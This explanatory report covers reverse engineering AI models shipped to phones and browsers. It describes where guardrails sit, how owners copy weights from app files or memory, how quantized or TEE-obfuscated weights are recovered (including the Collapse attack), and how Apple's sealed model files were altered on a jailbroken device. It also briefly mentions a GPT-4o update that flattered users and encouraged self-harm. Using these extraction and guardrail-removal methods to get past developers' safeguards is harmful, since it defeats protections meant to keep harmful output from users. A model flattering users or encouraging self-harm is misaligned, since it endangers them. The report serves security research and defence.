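# Reverse Engineering and Guardrail Removal in AI Models Distributed to User Devices

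## Models on user devices, their guardrails, and the argument that users can remove them

An on-device AI model runs on the user's own phone, laptop or browser rather than on the developer's server. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on mobile AI, gives the usual reasons for running models this way, which are that personal data stays on the device, answers come back faster, and features work without a connection. But running a model on the device also puts a copy of it on hardware that the developer does not control. The device's owner may try to recover the model from the product it came in, which is reverse engineering in the ordinary software sense. The owner may also try to remove the model's guardrails, meaning anything meant to stop it from giving harmful output.

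### From weights to a working model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a plan for combining them, called the architecture. Developers find the weights by training, an automatic process that adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the model predicts text well. The architecture specifies how many layers of calculation the model has and what each layer does with the previous layer's output. To answer a question, software converts the words into numbers, multiplies them by one table of weights after another, and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats. These calculations don't require an account, a licence check, or a connection to the developer, so a person who has the weights and knows the architecture has the whole model.

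The inference engine is the program that loads a model file and carries out the arithmetic. It can multiply only by numbers it can read. A developer may encrypt the file in storage, but during use the device has to hold either the true weights or a disguised version that yields the same answers. Attempts to hide a model depend largely on where and how the device holds these weights.

Size long kept large models off small devices. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 GB. Quantization shrinks the file by storing the weights at lower precision. Apple's technical report on the models behind Apple Intelligence (2025) describes compressing a model of about 3 billion weights to 2 bits per weight, which reduces its size from 6 GB to roughly 0.75 GB. The actual size is a little larger because Apple kept the vocabulary table at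 4 bits.

Two bits can distinguish only four values. Apple's method divides each weight by a scale factor, rounds the result to the nearest of four levels (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5), and multiplies by the scale factor again when the model runs. Rounding this coarse can badly damage a finished model, so Apple simulated the rounding during training so the weights could adapt, then trained small add-ons to recover some of the lost quality. After both steps, the file was an eighth the size of the 16-bit version, and the model scored modestly lower. It scored 64.4 against 67.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and 82.3 against 85.1 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

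Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to specialise it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular version that takes less computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small tables of numbers alongside each large table of weights. For a table of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, or four million numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank 32, the size that Apple's 2025 toolkit for app developers produced, stores two tables of 2,000 by 32. Together they hold 128,000 numbers, about 3% as many as the original. Companies use fine-tuning to turn a general model into a proofreader or a summariser, but anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model on whatever examples they like.

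### How the weights reach the user

The simplest way for users to get a model's weights is for the developer to post them for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Several open-weight models are small enough for a phone. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, lists Meta's Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion parameters, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini at 3.8 billion and Google's Gemma 2B. According to the survey, flagship phones in 2026 could run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or about 2 GB of weights.

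That limit is already rising. In July 2026 PrismML (2026), a Californian compression company, released Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of the open-weight model Qwen3.6 27B. The model has 27.8 billion parameters and would need about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. The smallest variant allows each weight only two possible values and takes up 3.9 GB. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports, citing the company's figures, that an iPhone with 12 GB of memory leaves only about 6 GB for a single app. PrismML reports a speed of 11 tokens (words or word fragments) per second on an iPhone 17 Pro and more than 90% of the uncompressed model's benchmark performance. The Apache 2.0 licence lets users modify and redistribute the model.

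A closed on-device model also arrives on the user's hardware, but inside an operating system, browser or app, and the developer intends to keep its weights secret. Apple's 3-billion-parameter model is one example. In June 2026 Apple announced a successor of the same size and a larger model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The full model stays in the device's flash storage, and a small selector block loads into memory the groups of weights, known as experts, that suit the request.

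Apple has not published a file size for the larger model. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, the technology writer Julien Simon (2026) studied it by watching which files a Mac read and how much memory it used. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so he did not open any model files or inspect the contents of memory. He found that the file holding the experts was 4.95 GB, or about two bits per parameter. Shortly after a long request, Apple's model and its safety models together used 2.0 GiB of memory, while an open model of the same class used about 15 GiB.

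Google ships a closed model, Gemini Nano, in the Chrome browser. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser tests the computer's graphics performance when a feature first requests the model, then downloads a suitable variant, such as one with 2 or 4 billion parameters. Many users learned of this only in May 2026, when they found the file on their disks, and some took it for spyware. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) describes a multi-gigabyte file that Chrome downloads by default on desktop computers. Google replied that it had offered the model since 2024, for uses including scam detection, and that users could now turn it off and remove it in the settings.

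A developer can go further and ship weights that work only inside protected hardware. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this on a small single-board computer. The device stores the model encrypted. Only a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the ordinary operating system, decrypts and runs it. If the design works, the user gets the model's answers but never its weights. Other designs put only selected layers inside the TEE so that the model runs faster.

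### Where a guardrail can sit

When a user sends a request to an on-device model, the developer can try to stop harm at several points. Apple's system is a convenient example because Apple has described so much of it.

An input filter, which is a separate classifier or list of rules, can check a request and block it before the main model processes it. An output filter does the same for the model's answer. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, explains that Apple uses both because a user may word a request so that it gets past the input check, and the output check can still catch the harmful answer. On the Mac that Simon observed, a process separate from the main model held two safety models of 300 million parameters each, one of them for images, and took 0.7 of the 2.0 GiB. The system log also contained a reference to a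 list of forbidden output tokens. Apple's 2025 report mentions an overrides list, on which a particular slur might trigger a warning in the writing tools or prevent the system from generating an emoji.

Developers can also put safety rules in the instructions, a block of text that the software places before everything the user types. Apple trained its model to prioritize instructions over the user's prompt and recommends that app developers use them to set a safe tone, though its engineers call this "not bulletproof".

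The remaining guardrails are in the weights. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals or by rewarding them. Apple calls its own work of this kind post-training alignment and does it in many languages. A developer can also remove texts on subjects such as biological weapons from the training data, to try to keep the model from learning dangerous information that it would otherwise have to refuse to give. Apple says it filters "unsafe material" out of its training data, but it mentions this alongside profanity and doesn't indicate that it means weapons science.

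The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes between model-based defences, which are part of the weights and hard to separate from the model, and scaffolding-based defences, such as filters, which are supplied alongside it. Instructions belong with the scaffolding because their text comes from the surrounding software, although the model's tendency to follow them is in the weights.

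Apple's engineers compare the whole arrangement to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where something harmful gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. The comparison is reasonable if users can only type, but it assumes that nobody can remove a guardrail.

### What a provider gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers has safeguards beyond the model and its filters. It can look for patterns of misuse, ask customers who they are, and close the accounts of those who break the rules. If the model behaves badly, the company can change it for everyone at once.

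Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI models to show the value of being able to withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its servers, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. The UK AI Security Institute notes that taking an open-weight model off its download page can still slow its spread, and a developer can try to make a bad version obsolete by releasing a safer one.

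Closed on-device models fall in between. Chrome checks for a new version of Google's Gemini Nano whenever it starts, and each update replaces the entire model. Chrome can also delete the model, even mid-session, for instance when disk space runs low. Apple updates its model along with the operating system, and its developer documentation page *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions between the 26.0 and 27.0 releases. The provider can therefore still patch the model if the device goes online and its owner accepts updates, but a copy extracted from the product would get no patches.

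Monitoring is harder to keep when a model runs on a user's device. Companies advertise that requests to on-device models never leave the device, and a provider that keeps this promise cannot read those requests for signs of misuse. The provider also may not have a user account it can close if it learns of misuse.

### The owner as adversary

A developer who wants to keep weights secret or guardrails in place has to treat the device's owner as the threat, whereas security engineers normally treat the owner as the person to protect from thieves and malicious software. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) defines this adversary precisely. The owner fully controls the device but lets the protected model run as designed, records everything it exposes, and tries to work out the secret weights from the recordings. The owner can also download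 the public base model that the developer fine-tuned to make the proprietary one, and can collect a little data of the kind the model handles, typically less than 1% of what the developer trained it on.

"Full control" needs unpacking, because a protection that holds at one level of access can fail at the next. Three levels matter.

An ordinary app has the least access. The operating system confines it to its own files and memory, and it can use a built-in model only by sending requests and reading answers. An owner who only installs apps and types into them has the same access. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, a privacy audit of AI in operating systems, warn that a finding at one level of access is not evidence about a stronger level. Their audit does not cover an attacker with root access.

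A user with root access has administrator rights over the operating system. Many laptop owners have most of these rights from the start, although some systems restrict access to certain files and processes even for administrators. Phone owners usually have to bypass the manufacturer's restrictions first, which is called rooting or jailbreaking. At its most extensive, this access includes control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and hardware for every other program. *FlexServe* (2026), which describes a system for running language models in protected phone hardware, assumes an attacker with this control, who can read or change any page of ordinary memory.

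A user who controls the boot process decides what software the device starts with. Most phones use secure boot, in which each piece of start-up software checks the manufacturer's signature on the next before running it. Gaining root access after start-up does not break this chain, so FlexServe can assume that the kernel was sound when the device started, even if an attacker took it over later. The prototype of Wang and colleagues treats the ordinary operating system as untrusted, but still relies on secure boot to guarantee the integrity of the software inside the TEE. What an owner gains by controlling the boot process therefore depends on which stages they control. On some devices, an owner can replace the ordinary operating system but cannot tamper with the protected one.

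Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat model, as does FlexServe. *LoREnc* (2026), which proposes a way to encrypt parts of a model, instead assumes that a user can readily inspect memory physically on a device they control, though it also excludes some physical attacks on the hardware that protects its keys. Such exclusions are common in hardware security and often sensible when the attacker is remote, but they are harder to accept when the attacker has physical access to the device.

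### The argument in four premises

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of research priorities, contains the core of the argument in a sentence: once a developer releases weights, the risks spread across borders and irreversibly, with safeguards that are "relatively easy to remove". The statement is about open-weight models. To reach a conclusion about every model that runs on a user's device, including those that Apple and Google mean to keep closed, the argument needs four premises:

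1. The owner of the device can get the model's weights in usable form.
2. The owner can remove the filters that sit outside the weights.
3. The owner can remove the refusals that training put into the weights, cheaply and without losing capability.
4. The resulting model adds a danger that was not already available.

If all four are true, guardrails will not stop a determined person from misusing a model on a device, so a developer deciding whether to ship the model should assess it as if it had no guardrails.

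The claim that users can get usable weights is true by definition for open-weight models. For closed models it is a question of fact, and whether the weights are usable matters because fragments of a model, or a scrambled file that runs only inside the original app, may be of little help to someone who wants to alter it. The claim that users can remove refusals has two conditions. The attack must be affordable, since one that needs a data centre is out of reach for most people. The model must also stay capable, since one that agrees to every request but produces nonsense is no use to anyone planning harm. A test that only counts refusals can therefore make an attack look more effective than it is.

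Whether a model without its guardrails adds danger depends on what else exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The danger also depends on what the model knows. Removing filters and refusals does not by itself supply facts that the model never learned, though further fine-tuning might.

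The premises also concern different people. Most phone owners could not recover a hidden model or edit its weights, but one skilled owner who manages it can post the altered copy for everyone else. The added danger depends mainly on who downloads that copy and what they could have obtained without it.

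## Extracting a hidden model from a device

Apple and Google want the weights of their on-device models to stay secret. Unless protected hardware runs the model, a developer can only make the weights hard to find or hard to read. Doing either is difficult, largely because of the form in which models are delivered to devices.

### A model is a data file

Before shipping ordinary software, a company compiles it, translating the programmers' source code into instructions for the processor. This removes most of the names and structure that made the code intelligible, so a reverse engineer has to work out what long sequences of simple instructions do together.

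A model usually ships as data rather than executable code. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that a model file lists the layers and their weights, while the inference engine supplies the processor instructions. The file has to follow a strict format so that the engine can find every layer and weight.

Models also come in few file formats. Writing fast code for each layer on each kind of chip is a lot of work, so most companies use one of a handful of existing engines. Most of these are open source, so anyone can look up how they read their files. Each format also has markings that make its files easy to recognise, so a device's owner can copy a model without understanding how it works.

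Some developers compile the model into processor instructions instead of shipping a separate model file, often merging several layers into one. This makes copying harder, but researchers have built decompilers for such models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes one called REDLC, which uses machine learning to recognise layers in the compiled code and rebuild the model in an editable form. It recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy. Models with unusual designs would presumably be harder to recover.

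### Copying the stored file

Static extraction means finding the model file without running the app. An Android app comes as an archive that anyone can unpack and search. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) did this for 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the device.

The study identified encrypted models by measuring each file's entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encryption makes bytes look random, which puts the entropy close to 8, while unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the machine-learning apps, or 41%, did not protect their models at all. Only 26% of the machine-learning apps from Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 66% of those from 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store that supplied most of the sample.

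Those apps are at least six years old, but a more recent sample looks no better protected. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 403 Google Play apps that used TensorFlow Lite, Google's engine for running models on mobile devices. The apps contained 1,345 readable models and only 21 encrypted ones. The true share of encrypted models is probably higher, because the study chose apps partly by standard model file names, and developers who encrypt a model may well rename it too.

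### Copying the model from memory

Encrypting a model stops someone who only unpacks the app from reading it, but the app must decrypt the model to run it. *Encryption and Real Time Decryption for protecting Machine Learning models* (Verma, 2021) describes a typical design. The developer encrypts the model with AES, a standard cipher, and keeps the key on a server. When the app needs the model, it fetches the key, decrypts the file in memory and passes the result to the inference engine. The app never writes the decrypted model to storage, but the engine still receives it in readable form.

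In dynamic extraction, the owner runs the app on their own device and copies the model from memory after the app has decrypted it, so they don't have to break the cipher or find the key. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that extra rounds of encryption do not prevent this, since a readable copy must be in memory before the app can use the model. The attack usually requires privileged access to the device, which an owner can often get. Most engines are also open source, which helps the attacker because the source code shows where the engine loads a model.

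Sun and colleagues tried a deliberately simple version of this attack on 82 apps that appeared to use encryption. They could get the model to run in only 29 of them, partly because many of the Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account. From those 29 they captured 18 models. The paper reports a 66% success rate, and later work such as the decompiler paper *NeuroDeX* (2025) repeats that figure, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. Neither percentage is a good estimate for apps in general, because the researchers favoured popular apps and spent at most about two hours on each. Many apps used the same commercial models, so capturing these 18 exposed 347 apps.

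Some developers went to considerable trouble to protect their models. One lending app encrypted each of its models, bundled them and then encrypted the bundle. Another app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. The researchers still found readable copies of both apps' models in memory. The developers of a malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand input features, assuming nobody could use the model without it. The researchers captured that list as the app decrypted it.

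They reported their findings to 12 companies and heard back from five. Two of the five said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those was waiting for hardware that could do it.

Attack tools have since improved. The 2020 method recovered 7 of the 21 encrypted models in the 2025 sample, while the newer method recovered 19. The newer method also captures the descriptions of inputs and outputs, which are often lost when someone copies a model from memory. Without them, the copy may be unusable. Still, custom encryption and custom engines make it much harder to identify and recover a complete model, according to the 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues. Encryption can turn a few minutes' work into hours or days, which will put off a casual user but may not stop a skilled one who plans to share the result.

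An owner who cannot read the device's memory has slower options. Measuring power use or processor cache activity can reveal a model's architecture and sometimes its weights. The owner can also send the model many requests and train a new model on the answers. The imitation has its own weights and may lack abilities that the requests did not draw on.

### Rounded weights are still readable

Developers quantize many of the models they put on phones, and one might expect the rounding to keep the real weights from the owner. The usual method converts each weight *w* to a whole number *q* like this:

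*q* = clip(round(*w* / *s* + *z*))

Here *s* is the scale, or the size of one step, and *z* is the zero point, the whole number that stands for a weight of zero. The clip operation limits the result to what the format can store, which for 8 bits is commonly −128 to 127. To reverse the conversion, one calculates:

*w* ≈ *s* × (*q* − *z*)

Suppose the scale is 0.02 and the zero point is 0. A weight of 0.137 divided by 0.02 is 6.85, which is rounded and stored in the file as 7. Multiplying 7 by 0.02 gives a recovered weight of 0.14, which is off by 0.003. For any weight within the format's range, the error is at most half a step, or 0.01. The owner can do this calculation because the scale and zero point must also be on the device for the engine to use the weights. Guyomard and colleagues conclude that quantization "does not act as a security mechanism".

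The original value of 0.137 is lost, but the shipped model never used it, so a copy of the quantized weights gives the same answers as the product. The same is true of Apple's 2-bit format. A device owner who could read that file would have everything Apple's software works with.

Rounding makes a model awkward to change because fine-tuning adjusts each weight by tiny amounts, and a weight stored as a whole number cannot change by less than one. The solution is to convert the whole numbers back to decimals with the formula above and train the decimal version. Guyomard and colleagues converted the image classifier in SafetyCore, a Google service that detects nudity in pictures, and noticed no significant difference between the two versions.

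A model's file format can be a similar obstacle. TensorFlow Lite's models are read-only, and its engine cannot train them. But Google publishes the format's specification, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues used it to write a program that rebuilds a model in an editable form. Rebuilding took less than 20 seconds on average for models of up to 30 MB.

### From small models to language models

The models in these studies were small, and most of them processed images. The largest captured model that Sun and colleagues list took up 20 MB, while the smaller of Apple's language models takes up about 750 MB. Wang and colleagues, who designed the protected system TZ-LLM, argue that language models face the same risk, but they base this claim on earlier studies of apps and do not report extracting a language model themselves.

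The same reasoning applies to a language model, because its weights also have to reach the processor as numbers that it can multiply. But the model's size can make extraction harder. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model is never all in memory at once, so a single copy of the memory would be incomplete. The device's owner would have to collect the rest over many requests or find a way to read the stored file. Finding that file may be easier than using it. Chrome users found Gemini Nano on their disks, but they would still have had to work out its format and get the model running outside Chrome.

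These studies give good evidence that device owners can get usable weights from small models in ordinary apps. Owners can probably do the same with the language models built into phones and browsers, but the studies did not test this.

### Reading and altering Apple's built-in models

Apple's operating systems contain hundreds of small models for particular tasks, such as sorting text messages and deciding when to finish charging the battery. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, November 2026) is a security analysis of these models. The researchers collected 1,137 artifacts (model files, bundles and loose files of weights), many of them copies of the same model on different platforms. More than half came from system software that anyone can download, even without an Apple device.

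The weights were readable in 368 of the artifacts. To check this, the researchers' program mostly sampled each file of weights and tested whether the bytes made sense as ordinary decimal numbers. Of the 281 files that passed, 43 had the same value throughout the sample, so passing is only weak evidence that those files hold real weights. The test can also miss readable weights in compressed formats. The other 769 artifacts were not necessarily protected, because the program found no encryption it recognised in any of the formats Apple used for weights.

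Apple compiles many of these models into a form that its devices can run but its standard developer tools cannot open. The researchers examined 855 such bundles and converted 155 of them into a form the tools could load and run. Another 566 ran in Apple's own software without conversion. The researchers assumed, but did not verify, that the converted models behave as they do on a device.

All of this concerns secrecy, or whether someone can read the weights. Apple did little to keep these models secret, but it did protect the integrity of those that ship with the operating system, which means preventing anyone from changing the weights the device uses. These models sit in a part of storage that is read-only while the device runs, and the device checks Apple's seal on that storage at start-up. Someone who gains root access to a standard iPhone can therefore read these models but cannot change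 them.

The researchers bypassed the seal on a jailbroken virtual iPhone, a simulated device running on a computer, and found no further check on individual model files. They then edited a model that chooses between grouping a user's events and showing the latest one. Changing four weights (16 bytes) reversed the model's answer on 7 of 8 test inputs and left the eighth at 50/50. Restarting the device restored the seal and the original answers, but the researchers believe that an attacker who controls the boot process could make such a change last.

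The 16-byte edit replaced about 8% of the model's weights file, which was only 208 bytes long. The result is good evidence that nothing checked the file. It does not show how much of a language model someone would need to change, and the study did not cover the one behind Apple Intelligence. The researchers saw the altered answers only when they queried the model directly, and did not observe the operating system acting on them.

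Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports, one about a model that crashes any app that loads it and two about leaks of internal information (build labels and a storage path). Apple declined all three, saying that none crossed a security boundary and that the crash "only crashes your own application process". The researchers agreed. They had not reported the weight edit because it requires root access, so Apple's reply does not cover it.

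Keeping a model's weights secret does more to prevent guardrail removal than protecting them from modification. An owner who can read the weights can copy them to another computer, alter them and run the result in any compatible engine, where the phone's integrity checks don't apply. Those checks do hinder someone who wants to change the phone's built-in assistant, and they protect users from malicious software that tampers with a model. Huang and colleagues describe an Android attack called TYPHON that rewrites selected weights in an app's model so that it gives wrong answers to chosen inputs and normal answers otherwise.

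### After someone has copied a model

Developers who cannot prevent copying can try to prove it with a watermark, a hidden behavior they build into the model. For example, an image classifier might give a particular wrong answer whenever a picture has a small square in one corner. The developer can then run such pictures through a suspect app and check whether it gives the same wrong answer.

THEMIS, the tool that Huang, Zhang and colleagues built, adds a watermark to a finished app without any training, so that an app store could do it for developers. It can do this by changing only the model's last layer. That layer takes a table of numbers *X* from the earlier layers, multiplies it by its weights *W* and adds a set of offsets *b*, which gives a score for every possible label:

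*Y* = *XW* + *b*

For the marked pictures, THEMIS swaps the score of the correct label with that of the chosen wrong one. This gives a new table of scores, *Y*′. It then solves for the weights that would produce those scores:

*W*′ = *X*⁺(*Y*′ − *b*)

*X*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *X*, used when *X* has no exact inverse. In laboratory tests, the watermarked models gave the chosen answer more than 80% of the time, and THEMIS treats any rate above 40% as proof of copying. The watermark reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when THEMIS had plenty of suitable pictures, and by up to 12.76 points when it had none.

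THEMIS marked 327 of the 403 Google Play apps. The rest failed because the app resisted repackaging or because the tool could not decrypt the model. THEMIS has to extract a model and make it editable before marking it, so an outsider could also copy and change the models in those 327 apps.

A thief can try to hide the watermark by converting the model to another format, or by having the new app alter the model's inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning might also erase it. The researchers did not test this because they reasoned that models in phone formats cannot be trained, but their own tool removes much of that obstacle. A watermark is also only useful if the owner suspects a product and can query it, so it may help against a competitor that sells a copied model, but not against a person who runs one at home.

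The law also applies mostly after a model has been extracted. A licence such as Apple's can forbid reverse engineering. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, with exceptions for purposes such as security testing and making programs work together. A developer may therefore have grounds to sue someone who breaks a model's encryption. The strength of those grounds is uncertain, partly because copyright protects human authorship and an automatic process sets a model's weights. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls the legal implications of extraction "underexplored". Legal risk probably deters established companies and researchers more than someone who posts a model anonymously, but it does not always deter companies. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases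 in which apps from different companies used the same model licence, including one shared by 12 companies.

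## Obfuscating and locking the weights

Obfuscation avoids the decryption step that lets a device's owner copy an encrypted model from memory. It changes the weights into different numbers that the processor multiplies directly, so the true weights never have to appear in ordinary memory. A small correction, made inside the model or afterwards, restores the right answers.

The simplest way to obfuscate weights needs no special hardware. A developer can multiply all the weights in one layer by 0.25 and those in a later layer by 4, and the model's answers stay the same if the operations in between preserve the scaling. This hides the original weights, but a device's owner can still copy the obfuscated model, run it elsewhere and fine-tune it. To make a copy useless, the developer has to remove part of the model and keep it where the owner cannot read it. Most designs for language models use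 a trusted execution environment (TEE) for this.

### Splitting the work between a TEE and a fast chip

A TEE could run the whole model, but the TEEs in many consumer devices have little memory and multiply slowly. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports that running language models entirely in a TEE takes 112 times as long as normal. Designers therefore often run the heavy multiplication on a fast chip that the owner can observe, such as a graphics processor, and keep only the secrets and some light computation in the TEE.

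Early designs hid part of the model and left the rest readable. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) sorted ten of them into five kinds. Four kinds used a trusted execution environment (TEE) to hold the last layers, the first layers, a random selection of middle layers, or the weights with the largest values. The fifth kept simple non-linear steps in the TEE and disguised the weights outside it.

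The researchers attacked one design of each kind. They combined the exposed parts with what they knew from public models, then trained the result on the protected model's answers. They used less than 1% as many queries as the model had training examples. The copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made without any exposed weights. With no protection, copies were 4.24 times as accurate, so hiding part of the model had achieved little.

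Zhang and colleagues say the problem arose because developers trained the model first and chose what to hide later, after training had spread private information through all the weights. Their design, TEESlice, leaves a public model unchanged outside the TEE and trains small private additions that run inside it. The device's owner then sees only weights that were already public. TEESlice matched the security of hiding the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier designs. Keeping private LoRA adapters in the TEE applies the same idea to larger models, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *AegisGuard* that passing data in and out of the TEE then causes long delays.

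TEESlice protects what a developer added to a public model. It does little against misuse, because anyone can download the public model and try to remove its guardrails.

### Four ways to disguise a table of weights

Other designs disguise the weights they leave outside the TEE. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *X* by a table of weights *W*. The fast chip holds a disguised table instead, multiplies *X* by it, and passes the result to the TEE, which converts it to *XW*.

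Adding a random number to every weight would hide them well. But to correct the result, the TEE would have to multiply *X* by the whole table of random numbers, which is as much work as multiplying by *W*. Practical schemes use disguises with a simpler structure. According to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, seven published schemes rely on just four of them, alone or in combination:

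| Disguise | What the fast chip holds | How the TEE recovers *XW* |
|---|---|---|
| Column permutation | *W*Π, where Π reorders the columns | Puts the columns of the result back in order |
| Column scaling | *WD*, where *D* multiplies each column by its own secret number | Divides each column of the result by that number |
| Sparse mask | *W* + *S*, where *S* is zero almost everywhere | Calculates *XS* and subtracts it |
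| Low-rank mask | *W* + *AB*ᵀ, where *A* and *B* are narrow tables | Calculates (*XA*)*B*ᵀ and subtracts it |

A low-rank mask can change every weight yet take little computation to remove because, like a LoRA adapter, it consists of two narrow tables. In a rank-2 mask, each table is two numbers wide.

A small example shows scaling and permutation together. Let *W* have the columns (3, 4) and (1, 0). The input (1, 1) should give (3 + 4, 1 + 0), or (7, 1). The developer multiplies the columns by 2 and 5, which gives (6, 8) and (5, 0), and then swaps them. The fast chip holds (5, 0) and (6, 8), so the same input gives (5, 14). The TEE swaps the results to get (14, 5) and divides them by 2 and 5, which restores (7, 1).

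Although the chip never held the original columns, it held their directions. Drawn as an arrow on graph paper, (6, 8) points in the same direction as (3, 4) but is longer. Suppose the developer made this model by fine-tuning a public base model. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so the matching column in the base model might be (2.9, 4.1). The cosine similarity between that column and (6, 8) is 0.9996, where 1 means the same direction, while its similarity to (5, 0) is only 0.58, so the owner can tell which column is which. The base column has a length of 5.02 and the disguised one a length of 10, so the secret multiplier must be about 2. Dividing the disguised column by the ratio of the lengths gives (3.01, 4.02), which is very close to the private weights.

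Masks also leave much of a column's direction visible. A sparse mask alters so few entries that the direction barely changes. A rank-2 mask can change a column of 768 numbers along only two directions, leaving its components in the other 766 untouched.

### Collapse, an attack on all four disguises

ArrowCloak, a scheme published in 2025, combines a low-rank mask with scaling and permutation. Its designers had already broken schemes that used only permutation and scaling, by matching columns to a base model as in the example above.

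In September 2026, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* presented Collapse, an attack on any combination of the four disguises. The paper assumes the attacker has the public base model and a small sample of task data. If the scheme uses a changing low-rank mask, the attacker also needs several differently disguised versions of the same weights. ArrowCloak and LoRO change the disguise from time to time so that nobody can study one for long, but each change exposes a new version. Collapse needs only four, so changing the disguise more often can make the weights easier to recover.

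Collapse first works out which columns correspond across versions. It takes a group of columns from each of two versions and counts the independent directions the groups span together. This count is lowest when both groups come from the same original columns, so the attacker can swap columns until the count stops falling.

Collapse then compares two separate batches of columns from the same pair of versions. The batches share the masks' directions and little else, so the attacker can identify those directions and remove the masks. Collapse then matches the columns to the base model and estimates their lengths. It treats the individual weights that differ most from the base model as likely parts of a sparse mask and replaces them with the base model's values. Fine-tuning on the task data corrects much of the remaining error.

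The researchers tested Collapse on two older models, BERT-Base for text and ViT-Base for images, and on two language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive and sorting pictures into 100 categories. Average accuracy over ten pairings of model and task was as follows:

| What the attacker had | Average accuracy of the copy |
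|---|---|
| The unprotected weights | 91.11% |
| Weights disguised by TSQP (scaling) | 90.53% |
| Weights disguised by LoRO (low-rank mask) | 90.63% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak (three disguises) | 90.33% |
| Weights under all four disguises | 89.97% |
| Only the public base model and the task data | 62.51% |

The disguises did stop a cruder attack, in which the researchers fine-tuned the disguised weights without first removing the disguises. Accuracy was only about 40%, well below what they got from the base model.

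These results are strong, but the researchers ran each setting only once, and every task involved choosing a label rather than writing text. They tested how each scheme transforms its weights rather than a finished product. An attacker may need even less than Collapse does. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), published a month earlier, describes an attack on ArrowCloak that uses only the public base model, its architecture and the exposed weights, with no task data or queries to the protected model.

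Because Collapse requires a base model, an owner who can use it can already download a model with similar general abilities and attack that model's guardrails instead. Collapse adds only what the developer's private fine-tuning contributed. That could be valuable to a competitor, but it increases the danger only if the fine-tuning added harmful knowledge that the base model lacked.

The same researchers propose a stronger scheme that mixes columns together. In the small example, it might replace the columns (3, 4) and (1, 0) with (5, 4), which is (3, 4) + 2 × (1, 0), and (6, 4), which is (3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0). Neither new column points in the same direction as an original column. The input (1, 1) now gives (9, 10). The TEE subtracts 9 from 10 to get 1, then subtracts twice that from 9 to get 7, which again restores (7, 1). The scheme also mixes rows, because mixing columns alone would leave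 other structure for an attacker to find.

Against this scheme, Collapse averaged 62.23%, about the same as an attacker would get from the base model alone. But with the smaller Qwen model, the attack reached 67% on film reviews, compared with 51% without the exposed weights. The scheme took 903 milliseconds to run one block of BERT-Base, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923. The researchers tested the scheme only against Collapse, which they had designed for the older disguises and did not adapt to the new one. They do not claim that the scheme is secure in general.

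### CoreGuard and the cost of fresh noise

Collapse does not help against a model that has no public relative, such as one that a company trained from scratch and never released. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CoreGuard*, had models with few open alternatives particularly in mind. Their system locks a model by shuffling the rows of the tables that receive each layer's input. These tables then work only if the input *x* arrives shuffled in the same way:

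(*x*π)(π*ᵀW*) = *xW*

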